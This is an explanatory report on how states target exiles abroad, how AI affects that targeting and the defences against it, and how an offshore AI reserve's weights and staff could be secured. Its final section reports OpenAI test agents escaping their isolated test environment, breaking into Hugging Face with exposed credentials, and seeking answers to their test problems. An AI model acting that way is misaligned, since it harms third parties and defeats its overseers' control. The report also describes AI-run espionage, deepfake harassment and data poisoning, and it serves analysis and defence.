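Flooding can still work by burying what other people write. In April 2026, accounts posting AI-written comments flooded social media posts about a Taiwanese opposition leader's visit to China. Taiwanese users recognised the accounts by their stiff wording, similar names and lack of personal history (HRIC, 2026), but hundreds of comments under one post still made the real ones hard to find. An exile who relies on replies to reach an audience could lose that audience even if nobody believes the bots. Better models will also make stiff wording less common.

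### AI-made sexual images

Sexual smears can do harm without a large audience. In May 2026 Laura Harth of Safeguard Defenders went public about AI-made pornographic images of her. She blamed Spamouflage, an influence network that Meta attributed in 2023 to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. *China’s transnational interference threatens digital rights globally* (Impiombato and Chang, 2026), a comment for the Berlin think tank MERICS, treats the campaign as a sign that Beijing now uses generative AI for attacks that are personal and easy to repeat. The attribution of the network is well established, but the public evidence linking it to these images is largely Harth's statement. She has, however, studied such campaigns for years, and the network has attacked her organisation before.

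Apple Peiqing Ni, who founded the China Dissent Network in Britain, posted about a Tiananmen commemoration and then found fake images on X that portrayed her as promiscuous and a drug addict. Police told her she could only report the images to X. X's automated system found no rule violation, and X suspended the account responsible only after the Guardian asked about it, according to HRIC.

Neighbours of the Hong Kong activist Carmen Lau had already received letters about the bounty on her. In late 2025, her former neighbours received letters posted from Macau with sexualised AI-made pictures of her. The Human Rights Foundation's statement *Asia-Pacific (China)* (2025) calls this the first known use of sexually explicit material against Hong Kong activists. Belltower.News' *Nirgends sicher* notes that nobody has been able to establish who sent the letters.

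The case of Rushan Abbas, who runs the Campaign for Uyghurs in the United States, is also uncertain. Harrison and Wisniak write in their study that the Chinese government used a deepfake video to discredit her, but their source is a statement by her organisation. Two months later they wrote that the government had "reportedly" done so, which is the better wording. The practice isn't limited to China, as New Lines Magazine's *How Iran Targets Women Dissidents Abroad* describes deepfake pornography among the methods used against Iranian women in exile.

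Harassers once needed a compromising photograph or considerable editing skill, but with AI they can now make a convincing fake from pictures of any activist who speaks in public. Nobody knows how common this has become. Free Press Unlimited's *AI-Driven violence threatens journalists’ safety and press freedom* found 58 incidents in Europe between 2022 and 2026 in which someone used AI to obstruct or intimidate journalists. In 17 of them, swindlers used a journalist's name or reputation to promote a scam. The low total isn't reassuring, because the count depends on journalists reporting incidents and covers few exiles. Still, the records don't support claims that state-made deepfakes are widespread.

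### Breaking in

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected what it called the first reported cyber-espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state, used Claude for several intrusions at once. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* says that the group targeted about 30 organisations and that investigators confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The confirmed number is a minimum, because a company can't easily check the networks its users attack, but these figures don't suggest that the group could break into every target it chose. Anthropic hasn't said that any of the targets were exile groups.

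A year later, Anthropic reported that state hackers and criminals were increasingly using AI to carry out large parts of an attack, not just to help with it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). One espionage campaign, aligned with Russia, targeted more than 20 organisations. CyberScoop also mentions a group of Chinese undergraduates who used AI to produce exploits, code that takes advantage of software flaws. Anthropic concludes that AI has removed the advantage in skill that state hackers had over lone criminals.

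If Anthropic is right, the change matters more for poorer governments than for China, which could already hire a company like I-Soon to break into an inbox. Tajikistan or Nicaragua might soon manage attacks that they would previously have needed a contractor to carry out. This is a projection, and nobody has published a case of such a state carrying out an AI-run intrusion into an exile organisation.

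Tests can indicate what a model is capable of before anyone misuses it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, runs some of its tests on simulated computer networks. A model that gets through one of these networks has shown that it can link many steps, such as finding a flaw, stealing a password and moving to another machine, without a person guiding it. This matters because a long attack fails if any necessary step fails.

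A simulation can be easier to attack than a real target, however. Its designers know that a route to the goal exists, while a real network may have none that the attacker can find. A test may also have no staff to notice strange activity and disconnect a machine, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. In other ways a real target can be easier, because real organisations postpone updates and reuse passwords, and a small exile group may have no security staff. A success rate from a simulated company network therefore can't be converted into the odds of a break-in at a Tibetan charity.

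Such a charity may not have a network worth moving through. Its secrets are mostly in Gmail, Signal and a few phones, and attackers usually get at them by persuading someone to type a password or approve an app. They need a believable email more than they need skill at moving between servers. That skill would matter much more against an organisation that runs its own servers, as an AI laboratory does.

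Open-weight models generally trail the best hosted ones, which gives defenders some time before the strongest hacking abilities become available to anyone with suitable hardware. The delay offers little protection at the other stages, because translating a threat or summarising a dissident's posts doesn't require the best model. According to the user, Chinese police teams were already trying models they could run themselves.

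### Does AI help exiles as well?

AI also helps the people whom states pursue. Gmail's spam filter, which relies on machine learning, caught the email with the doctored Uyghur text editor before the recipients noticed it. A small organisation can use a language model to translate threats, check an unfamiliar file name or search thousands of leaked pages in a language its staff can't read. Investigators will probably get through another leak like I-Soon's much faster.

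There is less published evidence of these benefits than of misuse, partly because companies write reports about accounts they ban and not about activists who avoided a malicious link. Using the tools also carries a risk, since an activist who pastes a source's message into a chatbot shares it with another company. HRIC advises human rights defenders to be cautious about giving AI services confidential information.

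Hosted models also help defenders because they leave logs. A police officer who has ChatGPT polish his reports gives an American company a copy of text that outsiders would otherwise not see. Without that mistake, the public would know far less about "cyber special operations". Anthropic says it banned every account tied to the surveillance operations it found and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026) argues that AI companies should do more to curb such misuse, including by preserving evidence. Every case in the paper comes from Anthropic's report, which shows how much outsiders depend on what the companies choose to disclose.

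This advantage lasts only while states use hosted models. Klein told Axios that Anthropic had seen users switch to open models when its safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble. Mali's government ended up running its surveillance platform locally with other models, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). The published cases are therefore probably a biased sample, because they include careless users and those who wanted the best model but miss anyone who worked offline from the start.

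Large surveillance systems can also expose their owners. The researcher who uncovered the Zhangjiakou platform said he was surprised by how easy it was to get into. Combining thousands of dossiers in one database helps analysts work faster, but it also gives a leaker or hacker more to take. Exiles might then learn who was watching them, though a breach would be worse for them if criminals or another hostile government found the files first.

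### Fear and volume

AI is best at increasing output, which may not be what silences exiles. Most of the 50,000 posts had no visible effect, and fake accounts can't arrest an exile's father, however many there are. By contrast, a few letters were enough to expose Lau to people who had lived near her, and one phone call was enough for Nuria Zyden's family to make their fear plain.

The volume of abuse has some effect on the person who receives it. Harrison and Wisniak cite research in which 40 percent of women journalists who reported digital threats or harassment had since stopped covering certain stories. Targets see even the messages that nobody else reads, so low engagement is a poor measure of harm. But the 40 percent figure concerns harassment in general, and nobody has tested whether exiles withdraw sooner when AI writes the abuse.

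If online harassment works mainly by frightening exiles, AI may matter more for compiling dossiers on them than for writing posts. An anonymous insult is much more frightening when it mentions the street where the target's mother lives or the school the target's daughter attends. Officers used to reserve such research for targets they considered important, but software can now do much of it for people who are barely known.

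## What has protected exiles, and how well does it work?

AI can make a malicious message more convincing, but several defences work however convincing the message is. The best tested is Lockdown Mode, a setting Apple introduced in 2022 for the few people a government might target with spyware.

### Lockdown Mode

Spyware often gets into a phone through features that process data from strangers, so Lockdown Mode switches many of them off. An iPhone in this mode blocks most message attachments, FaceTime calls from people its owner has never called, and some complex web technologies. It also disables links in Apple's Messages app, which might have protected al-Masarir's phone if the mode had existed in 2018.

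In March 2026 Apple said it knew of no successful commercial spyware attack on a device in Lockdown Mode, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026). MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked* (2026) reports that Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who runs Amnesty International's security lab, said his team had seen no evidence of such an attack either. gHacks' *Security experts say that Apple's Lockdown Mode blocked NSO spyware* describes a Pegasus attack that exploited Apple's smart-home software. Researchers found that Lockdown Mode had blocked it on one target's phone and displayed a notification.

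Nearly four years without a known failure is a good record, especially since Amnesty and Citizen Lab examine many phones and have good reason to publicise any failure. But nobody knows how many targets use the mode. If very few do, investigators would find few failures even if it offered little protection. Spyware good enough to defeat it might also leave fewer traces.

The main drawback is inconvenience. *Experiencing Apple's Lockdown Mode* (Mader, Eichenmüller and colleagues, 2024) describes how one researcher used an iPhone in this mode for three months and kept notes. He found restrictions that Apple hadn't mentioned, for instance on sharing contacts, and so many notifications that they were more annoying than useful. A real warning, like the one about the smart-home attack, could easily get lost among them. The study covers one person who was not at special risk, so it is evidence about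 daily use and not about security.

Mader and colleagues also cite two technical weaknesses in Lockdown Mode. A website can detect that a visitor is using it, which might mark the visitor as someone with secrets. A security company also showed that an attacker could make an iPhone appear to be in Lockdown Mode without any of its protection, so exiles should switch it on before they have reason to suspect an attack.

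Lockdown Mode may also help if someone seizes the phone. The FBI could not get into an iPhone in Lockdown Mode that it had taken from an American reporter, Hannah Natanson, though Mader and colleagues caution that the mode may not have been the reason. Such protection could matter to exiles who travel through countries whose police cooperate with their home state.

Lockdown Mode is free, but it works only on Apple devices with fairly recent software. heise online's *Apple* warns that attackers can exploit older versions of iOS, from 13 to 17. Many of the people who need the mode may never have heard of it, an impression Mader and colleagues formed from interviews with democracy activists that they have not yet published.

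### Security keys

Lockdown Mode does little to protect someone who types a password into a fake login page. A hardware security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or is held against a phone, is a better defence. When its owner logs in, the browser ties the key's response to the address of the site requesting it. A fake Google page can still collect the password, but the key's response to that page won't work on the real Google site.

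This should defeat GLITTER CARP's fake login pages, including any that can pass on a code from an authenticator app, as long as the account doesn't also accept a weaker method. It wouldn't have stopped SEQUIN CARP, which used Google's real login page, so people still need to read permission screens and check which apps are connected to their accounts.

A security key costs a few tens of dollars, and each user needs a spare in case they lose one. An organisation of 20 people could therefore give everyone two keys for less than the lowest price I-Soon allegedly charged for hacking one inbox. There seem to be no published figures on how many attacks on exiles these keys have stopped, so the case for them rests on how they work.

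### Threat notifications and help lines

An exile who takes no precautions may still get a warning. Apple has sent spyware notifications several times a year since 2021, to users in more than 150 countries, according to Business Today's *Are you getting spyware alerts to iPhone's lock screen*. A round in August 2026 reached 110 countries. Another reached 99 at the end of October, according to Smalley's *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware* (2026). The October recipients included Ragıp Soylu, a journalist in Turkey who had already received two notifications that year, and Radwan Mortada, a Lebanese filmmaker whom attackers had targeted with Pegasus in 2017 and 2021.

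A notification doesn't block an attack or prove that it worked. Engadget's *Apple sends out warnings to targets of mercenary spyware attacks* (2026) reports that Apple describes its notifications as high-confidence but admits that it can never be certain. Apple doesn't name the attacker, and it won't explain how it detects attacks because spyware makers could use that information. Costin Raiu, a researcher who verified several of the October notifications, had found no sign of compromise in the phones' logs by early November. Some members of Germany's parliament and government also received notifications. Soha's *Tất cả người dùng iPhone chú ý cảnh báo khẩn từ Apple* (2026) reports that the German cybersecurity agency advised recipients to treat their phones as possibly compromised, much as Citizen Lab does.

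The value of a notification depends on what the recipient does next. The Serbian student's notification led to a forensic examination and then a public finding about Pegasus. Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* quotes the lab's John Scott-Railton calling the number and geographic spread of people who posted about the August round "pretty unprecedented". Apple had just made its notifications more prominent, so part of the increase may have come from more people noticing them.

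Attackers can imitate these warnings, as GLITTER CARP did with its fake Google alerts. A genuine Apple notification never asks the recipient to open a link, install anything or give a password. Anyone unsure can sign in to their Apple account directly, rather than through the message, and check whether the warning appears there.

Most exiles can't examine a phone themselves. Apple refers them to the Digital Security Helpline of Access Now, a digital rights group, and Citizen Lab and Amnesty also investigate cases. These organisations depend on donors. Meta's *Fighting Spyware* (2026) calls the work "consistently under-resourced" and announces a contribution to a fund that supports dozens of such groups, without giving the amount. The US government reportedly ended some projects on transnational repression after a review of foreign aid that began in January 2025, according to the Congressional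 Research Service. In July 2026 the government began asking for proposals for new research on the subject.

### Police warnings and safe houses

Physical protection can work very well for the few people who get it. In October 2025 French police and the domestic intelligence service suspected a plot to kill the founder of a Russian group that exposes prison abuse. They moved him between safe houses until they could arrest suspects. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan add that Belgian police warned Darya Safai, an Iranian-Belgian member of parliament, of a possible kidnapping, and that intelligence officials in Costa Rica advised a Nicaraguan journalist to move house and avoid public places.

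The French case combined a warning with a place to hide and a criminal investigation that could end the danger. The journalist in Costa Rica got mainly advice, and following it would have meant giving up his home and much of his public life. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan find that police protect very few people and that everyone else has to spend their own time and money on security. Police also have to learn of a plot beforehand, usually from an intelligence service or an informant.

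Australia, France and the United Kingdom have launched websites that explain exiles' rights and how to report threats. Germany's interior ministry has published a guide for victims and opened a hotline, according to Deutschlandfunk. These services are cheap and open to anyone, but reporting a threat helps only if somebody acts on the report. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan argue that the websites need to come with police training, visits to diaspora communities and money for exile groups.

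The UK has done more than most countries to protect exiles, with police training, a task force and a parliamentary inquiry that reported in July 2025. But attacks continued. That December, someone assaulted a former adviser to Imran Khan, Pakistan's imprisoned former prime minister, outside the adviser's house in Britain, and men tried to force their way into another Khan supporter's home. Pakistani dissidents describe a concerted campaign, though the evidence for it seems to be mainly their own account.

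Roshaan Khattak's case is closer to that of an AI researcher. He is a Cambridge postgraduate who studies enforced disappearances in the Pakistani province of Balochistan. He has received threats over his research and has struggled to get help from the police or university officials. A national task force is of limited use to a student if the people he asks for help don't know what to do.

### Which commitments are binding?

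Most recent international commitments do not oblige a government to protect a particular exile. In June 2025 the leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, called transnational repression a threat to human rights and national security and promised better monitoring and more resources. A European Parliament resolution that November urged EU countries to coordinate their data and impose sanctions. The British inquiry's recommendations do not create such an obligation either.

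*A New Age of Espionage and Intimidation* (Inasaridze, 2026) finds a similar weakness in the EU's own programmes. The European Democracy Shield, the EU's main plan against foreign interference, doesn't mention transnational repression. EU emergency support for human rights defenders is available only outside the EU, so an activist who reaches Berlin may lose access to it.

Criminal law can give exiles binding protection. Sweden makes it a crime to spy on refugees for a foreign state, an offence called "refugee espionage". In January 2026 Germany's parliament voted to make it a crime to exert influence for a foreign state or to work as an agent for that purpose. Such laws can help against people who inform on a diaspora group or photograph protesters, because police can arrest them, but they are much less useful against the officials who assign the work.

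Refugee law's ban on returning people to a country where they face persecution is the oldest binding rule protecting exiles, and probably the most important. Democracies still deport dissidents, however, as the German and American cases of 2025 and 2026 showed. US immigration officers also detained a former political prisoner from Nicaragua, a student protester from Venezuela, and Guan Heng, who had filmed detention centres in Xinjiang. All three were still in the United States as of April 2026, according to Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan. A lawyer and a secure residence permit may protect someone in their position better than a phone secured against hacking.

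### WhatsApp v NSO

Technology companies have sued the firms that sell spyware. In May 2019 NSO exploited a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to target about 1,400 devices with its Pegasus spyware, and WhatsApp sued that October. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton, in California, found that NSO had broken federal and state hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service, and in May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages, according to *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026).

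In October 2025 Hamilton judged the punitive award excessive and limited it to nine times the compensation, according to *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (Kovacs, 2025). The total is now about $4.4 million, or a little over $3,000 for each targeted device, and it goes to WhatsApp, not to the people NSO's customers spied on.

Hamilton also issued a permanent injunction, which matters more than the damages. NSO may not develop or sell technology that interacts with WhatsApp, or open accounts there, without permission, and must delete any code that depends on it. NSO had warned that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*. Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal, according to MLex's *NSO loses bid to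 stay US injunction against installing Pegaus spyware* (2025). The Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) reports that NSO is appealing the liability findings, the injunction and the damages. The appeal court does not appear to have ruled yet.

In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. Andrew Blaich, an investigator at Meta, had tied 23 new WhatsApp accounts and a series of malicious links to NSO, based on how the accounts were registered, the devices involved and connections to servers that NSO was known to control. WhatsApp withheld the details because it feared that spyware companies would use them to avoid detection. On 16 October Hamilton denied the motion because WhatsApp had not proved a violation by "clear and convincing evidence", though she did not find that NSO had obeyed the injunction. She wrote that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by withholding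 information, according to *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026).

Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at Access Now, told Smalley that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". Her worry is reasonable. Apple dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in 2024 because it feared exposing security information, and new Pegasus servers appeared after Marczak first published his findings. But Hamilton had a point too, since a court can't punish a company just because its opponent claims to have secret proof. Marczak's detailed explanation of his methods helped al-Masarir win his case, though al-Masarir had to meet only a lower standard of proof, the balance of probabilities.

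Even a perfectly enforced injunction would protect only WhatsApp and its users' accounts. NSO's chief executive confirmed in court that the company looks for other ways into a phone, including browsers and operating systems. Spyware infected the Serbian student's phone through Apple's iMessage at least six weeks after the injunction.

### Spyware rules and sanctions

The United States has used the widest range of measures against spyware companies. In November 2021 it put NSO and another Israeli company, Candiru, on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) notes that officials will, by default, refuse licences for exports to the two companies. A 2023 executive order prohibits federal agencies from using spyware that foreign governments have used against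 activists or journalists. In 2024 the Treasury imposed sanctions on members of the Intellexa consortium, which makes Predator.

These rules bind American companies and agencies, and a vendor can lose suppliers and customers because of them. *NSO Group argues WhatsApp injunction threatens existence, future U.S. government work* (Starks, 2025) reports that NSO argued the injunction would prevent the US government from using its products, which suggests that the company still hoped for American business. But a president can revoke an executive order without Congress, and officials can remove names from a sanctions list.

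The United States has eased some of these restrictions. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted sanctions on several people connected to Intellexa, reportedly because they had separated from the consortium. In 2024 the Commerce Department removed another company from the Entity List after the company took steps to prevent misuse, which suggests that easing restrictions isn't always a retreat. A vendor has little reason to reform if it can never get off the list. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service believed that the executive order was still in force. It also noted that the intelligence agencies didn't discuss transnational repression in their 2025 and 2026 threat assessments, although they had in 2024.

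Outside the United States, controls on spyware are uneven. Israel's defence ministry must approve each sale of Pegasus to a foreign government, but Inasaridze writes that it still approves sales to states with long records of serious abuse. Britain and France lead the Pall Mall Process, which has produced a voluntary code on how governments should control spyware exports. Freedom House's *TNR Watch* (2026) reported in February that a code for companies was still to come. Greece went further in 2026, when a court there convicted spyware executives in what Meta calls the first criminal conviction of its kind.

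Governments also punish the officials who pursue exiles. By December 2024 the United States had restricted visas for more than 100 people, some of them relatives of officials, under a policy it adopted after Khashoggi's murder. It had restricted visas for over 20 more for misusing spyware. In March 2025 it sanctioned Hong Kong officials for intimidating 19 activists abroad. A 1981 law also prohibits arms sales to countries that the president finds have consistently harassed people in the United States, but no president had invoked it by October 2023. An arms ban would hurt a government like Saudi Arabia's far more than visa bans on a few officers, which is presumably why presidents avoid it.

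### Has any of this reduced targeting?

There is good evidence that some measures have protected particular people. Lockdown Mode blocked a Pegasus attack, and French police protected a man's life until they could arrest the suspects, but there is no good evidence that any measure has reduced targeting overall.

Someone used Pegasus on the Serbian student four years after NSO went on the Entity List, and Hong Kong police announced warrants over the "Hong Kong Parliament" four months after the American sanctions. The measures clearly didn't stop the practice, though there might have been more attacks without them.

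Apple's figures can't show whether spyware attacks have fallen. The number of countries where it notified users fell from 110 to 99, but Apple doesn't publish the number of people notified, and the fall could reflect a change in what it can detect. A rise would be just as ambiguous, since better detection would produce more notifications even if attacks fell. Freedom House has found that at least 19 governments used spyware on dissidents abroad, but that count is cumulative, so it can't show a decline either.

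A better test would be to examine the phones of the same few hundred exiles every few months, whether or not they suspected anything. Researchers could compare infection rates before and after a measure took effect, and between users and non-users of Lockdown Mode. The second comparison would be difficult because people who turn it on are probably more careful in other ways and may face more attacks. The study would also need to cover phishing, or it would miss governments that had switched from spyware to fake login pages.

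If defences work, spyware vendors should have to pay more for software flaws and charge their customers more, and poorer governments should stop buying. NSO's warning that it might go out of business is weak evidence that this is happening, because the company was trying to persuade a judge not to act against it and was still operating a year later.

### Why relatives remain exposed

None of these measures protects an exile's father in Beijing from a police visit, because the host state has no authority there. Sanctions might deter a senior official who wants to send his children to an American university, but a local officer with no plans to travel has little to lose from a visa ban.

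Moving relatives abroad is the only way to put them out of the origin state's physical reach, but it is difficult. They need passports, visas and, in some countries, permission to leave. Family reunification rules usually favour spouses and young children over parents and siblings, who are often the people officials threaten. Elderly parents may lose their pensions, doctors and friends, and some will refuse to go. Someone also has to pay for housing and care, possibly for decades.

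Timing is also difficult, because relatives can leave most easily before the state takes an interest in them, when the future exile may not yet see a reason for them to go. Later, the state can refuse to let them leave, as China now can with some AI executives' families. Several passport applications from one family at once could itself attract attention.

Moving part of a family may shift the pressure to those who stay. Hong Kong police questioned two of Carmen Lau's aunts and an uncle, relatives whom few visa programmes would cover. The relatives who do leave become exiles themselves, and their home state can try to infect their phones and question their friends at home. But its police could no longer summon them at midnight, which no police force or technology company in the host state can prevent while they remain at home.

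## How would AI raise the cost of keeping researchers and model weights safe abroad?

An offshore reserve would have to protect its staff from everything that already happens to exiles, and it would also have computers worth attacking. No one is publicly known to have built one, so any estimate of the cost of protecting it has to rely on AI companies' experience and on arithmetic.

### What the regime would want

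The regime could steal the weights, destroy them, or tamper with them so that the model fails or misleads its users. It could also frighten the staff into quitting. These aims require different defences.

A regime with strong models of its own may care least about theft. It would gain little by copying weights no better than its own, and the reserve would still have the original. If it feared that the reserve might one day help remove it from power, it would gain more by disabling the reserve. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) allow for both motives in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, writing that states have strong incentives to acquire the most advanced AI capabilities or to stop rivals from acquiring them.

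Theft would still matter to a poorer regime that had no comparable model, or to a rich one that had fallen behind. A stolen copy would also let a regime's engineers search in private for inputs that make the model fail, so theft could be a step towards tampering.

An attacker can tamper with a model without reaching its weights by planting misleading text in its training data. An offshore reserve would be unusually exposed to this. To be useful to people at home, its models would need a lot of text in their language, and an entrenched regime would control much of what is published in that language. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to hold all outside data in a separate area until software and people have checked it. But they concede that reliable detection is an unsolved research problem and that today's best methods don't stop a sophisticated attacker.

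Frightening the staff may be a state's cheapest option, because a model loses its advantage if nobody improves it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a competitor could match a stored model two years later with about an eighth of the computing power originally needed. If its researchers went home or stopped contributing, a reserve would still have its weights, but they would lose value every month.

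### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the standard reference on protecting weights. The report sorts attacks into five classes by the resources behind them and, for each class, defines a security level that should stop it.

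| Security level | Attacks it should stop | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable hacker | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
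| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders are in the third class because stopping them takes about as much investment as stopping a crime syndicate. They have far less money and expertise than a syndicate, but their access makes up for it.

The most capable states can run more than 100 operations of the fourth class every year, so a large regime could easily direct one at an offshore reserve. If it thought the reserve threatened its survival, it might make the attack one of its few top priorities. Tajikistan or Nicaragua probably couldn't mount either kind of attack, so the right level of security depends heavily on which regime the researchers have left.

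These budgets can make attacks look more expensive than they are. RAND points out that a state reuses its hacking tools, so one more attack costs it much less than developing everything from scratch. AI could lower the cost further. The classes assume human labour, so if software agents can do the work of some of those 100 people, a state with a smaller budget could run an operation of the same class. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 study, expects AI to help less well-funded attackers in particular.

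The levels are based on informed opinion rather than measurements. RAND's experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought level 3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND also considered only theft, so a reserve could meet level 5 in full and still lose its only copy of a model in a fire.

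RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against targets on their own soil. This supports going abroad, because a regime can send police to a laboratory at home but has to hack, recruit or threaten someone to reach one in another country.

### What the highest level demands

At level 5, weights that customers aren't using are kept on a network with no outside connection. Nobody enters the room that holds them without supervision, and guards regularly inspect every device. The organisation makes its own software and hardware or gets them from extremely reliable suppliers. It protects executives and staff who handle sensitive material, both at work and outside it. There are eight independent layers of security. If something breaks, engineers may not connect an outside device to fix it, even if that means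 the model stays offline.

In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve security level 5 (SL5) and that doing so would probably require help from a government's national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, concentrates on whatever takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that a laboratory could switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to.

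One of the draft's better ideas is to physically limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The largest models take up terabytes. At 100 kilobytes a second (an invented figure), copying out a one-terabyte model would take almost four months, even for an attacker who had defeated every other defence. Staff could still ask the model questions, since the answers are short.

Much of the rest would be out of reach for a small group. According to Thiergart and colleagues, today's commercial AI chips lack some of the protections that level 5 needs, and buyers have to approach manufacturers years in advance to get them. A chip company has no commercial reason to consider such a request from 50 exiles, though it might consider one from Google.

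Vetting would be harder still. The draft's highest tiers require interviews with candidates and their referees. Many of an emigrant's referees would live in the origin state, where a call to a former professor could reveal to the regime who was joining the reserve. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough for level 5 and raise the possibility of government help. But governments usually treat close relatives in a hostile country as a security risk, so official vetting might exclude many of the people the reserve was meant for.

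Existing laboratories are probably a long way from level 5. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker says that weights are sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which even RAND's level 2 does not allow. He expects companies to stop this.

### Protecting what people know

Weights are files that an organisation can lock up, but researchers also know how to build better models, and they can pass on some of that knowledge in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied RAND's five levels to this kind of knowledge, with help from 20 experts at a workshop in May 2025. The experts worried most about human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion, seduction and placing an agent among job applicants, and about staff who talk too much. They thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and former employees.

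The main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that no one person has all of it. This is awkward in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several teams. It is especially so in a small organisation, because if only three people understand how to train the model, their knowledge can't be divided much further.

The higher levels also restrict how people live. At level 4, staff would face strict rules on foreign travel and have to report personal relationships and submit social media posts for review. Level 5 would also ban remote work and might house staff on site. Someone who has just escaped a government that monitored her travel and friendships may not want to join an employer that does the same, even for her protection, and her refusal would benefit that government.

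Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that the lower levels are much easier to reach, and a reserve should start there. Levels 1 and 2 are mostly ordinary good practice, such as encrypted disks, training, and telling people only what they need to know.

### Linwei Ding and the limits of watching files

One insider can take a lot of knowledge, as a case at Google showed. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* reports that a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, for the benefit of China. The verdict came in early 2026 after an 11-day trial. Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026) reports that each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison.

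Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to Information Age's *Google engineer guilty of stealing AI secrets*. In December 2023, two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer. Prosecutors charged him about three months later. He was able to copy files for almost a year even though Google has far more security staff than any exile group could hire.

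SecureWorld's *Former Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets for China* (2026) reports that the documents Ding stole described Google's AI infrastructure. As plain text, 2,000 pages take up only a few megabytes, and a one-terabyte model is more than 100,000 times larger. A limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of model weights for months would therefore barely slow someone stealing documents, as Ding did.

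The case is weaker evidence about coercion, because nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone threatened Ding or his family. Long prison sentences may deter people who steal for money or advancement, but they will have less effect on a researcher who believes her parents will go to prison if she refuses to steal. One conviction also doesn't justify distrusting Chinese engineers in general, and a reserve that distrusted them would lose the people it needed.

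### How OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability. The tests were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with software. They concluded that Hugging Face might have answers to their test problems, and started breaking in with login credentials that other people had left exposed online.

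Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems. They ran code on 41 of its server processes, gained administrator-level control of a group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach counts 17,613 recorded actions, roughly 3,500 a day, between 9 July and 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access. A human team could have done the same, but it would have needed many people working in shifts.

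OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test. In early July, after agents had taken over the software service, OpenAI shut it down and fixed some weaknesses, then resumed testing on 7 July. It connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

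The breach is better evidence than results from simulated networks, because the target was real. But it doesn't show that agents could break into a level 5 facility, since Hugging Face has to accept files from strangers over the internet and some of its users had exposed their credentials. The agents also ran on the computers of one of the world's best-equipped laboratories, and one of the two models involved was an unreleased research prototype. A regime with weaker models might not be able to repeat the attack yet.

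OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. A regime that ran its own models would have such safeguards only if it chose to add them.

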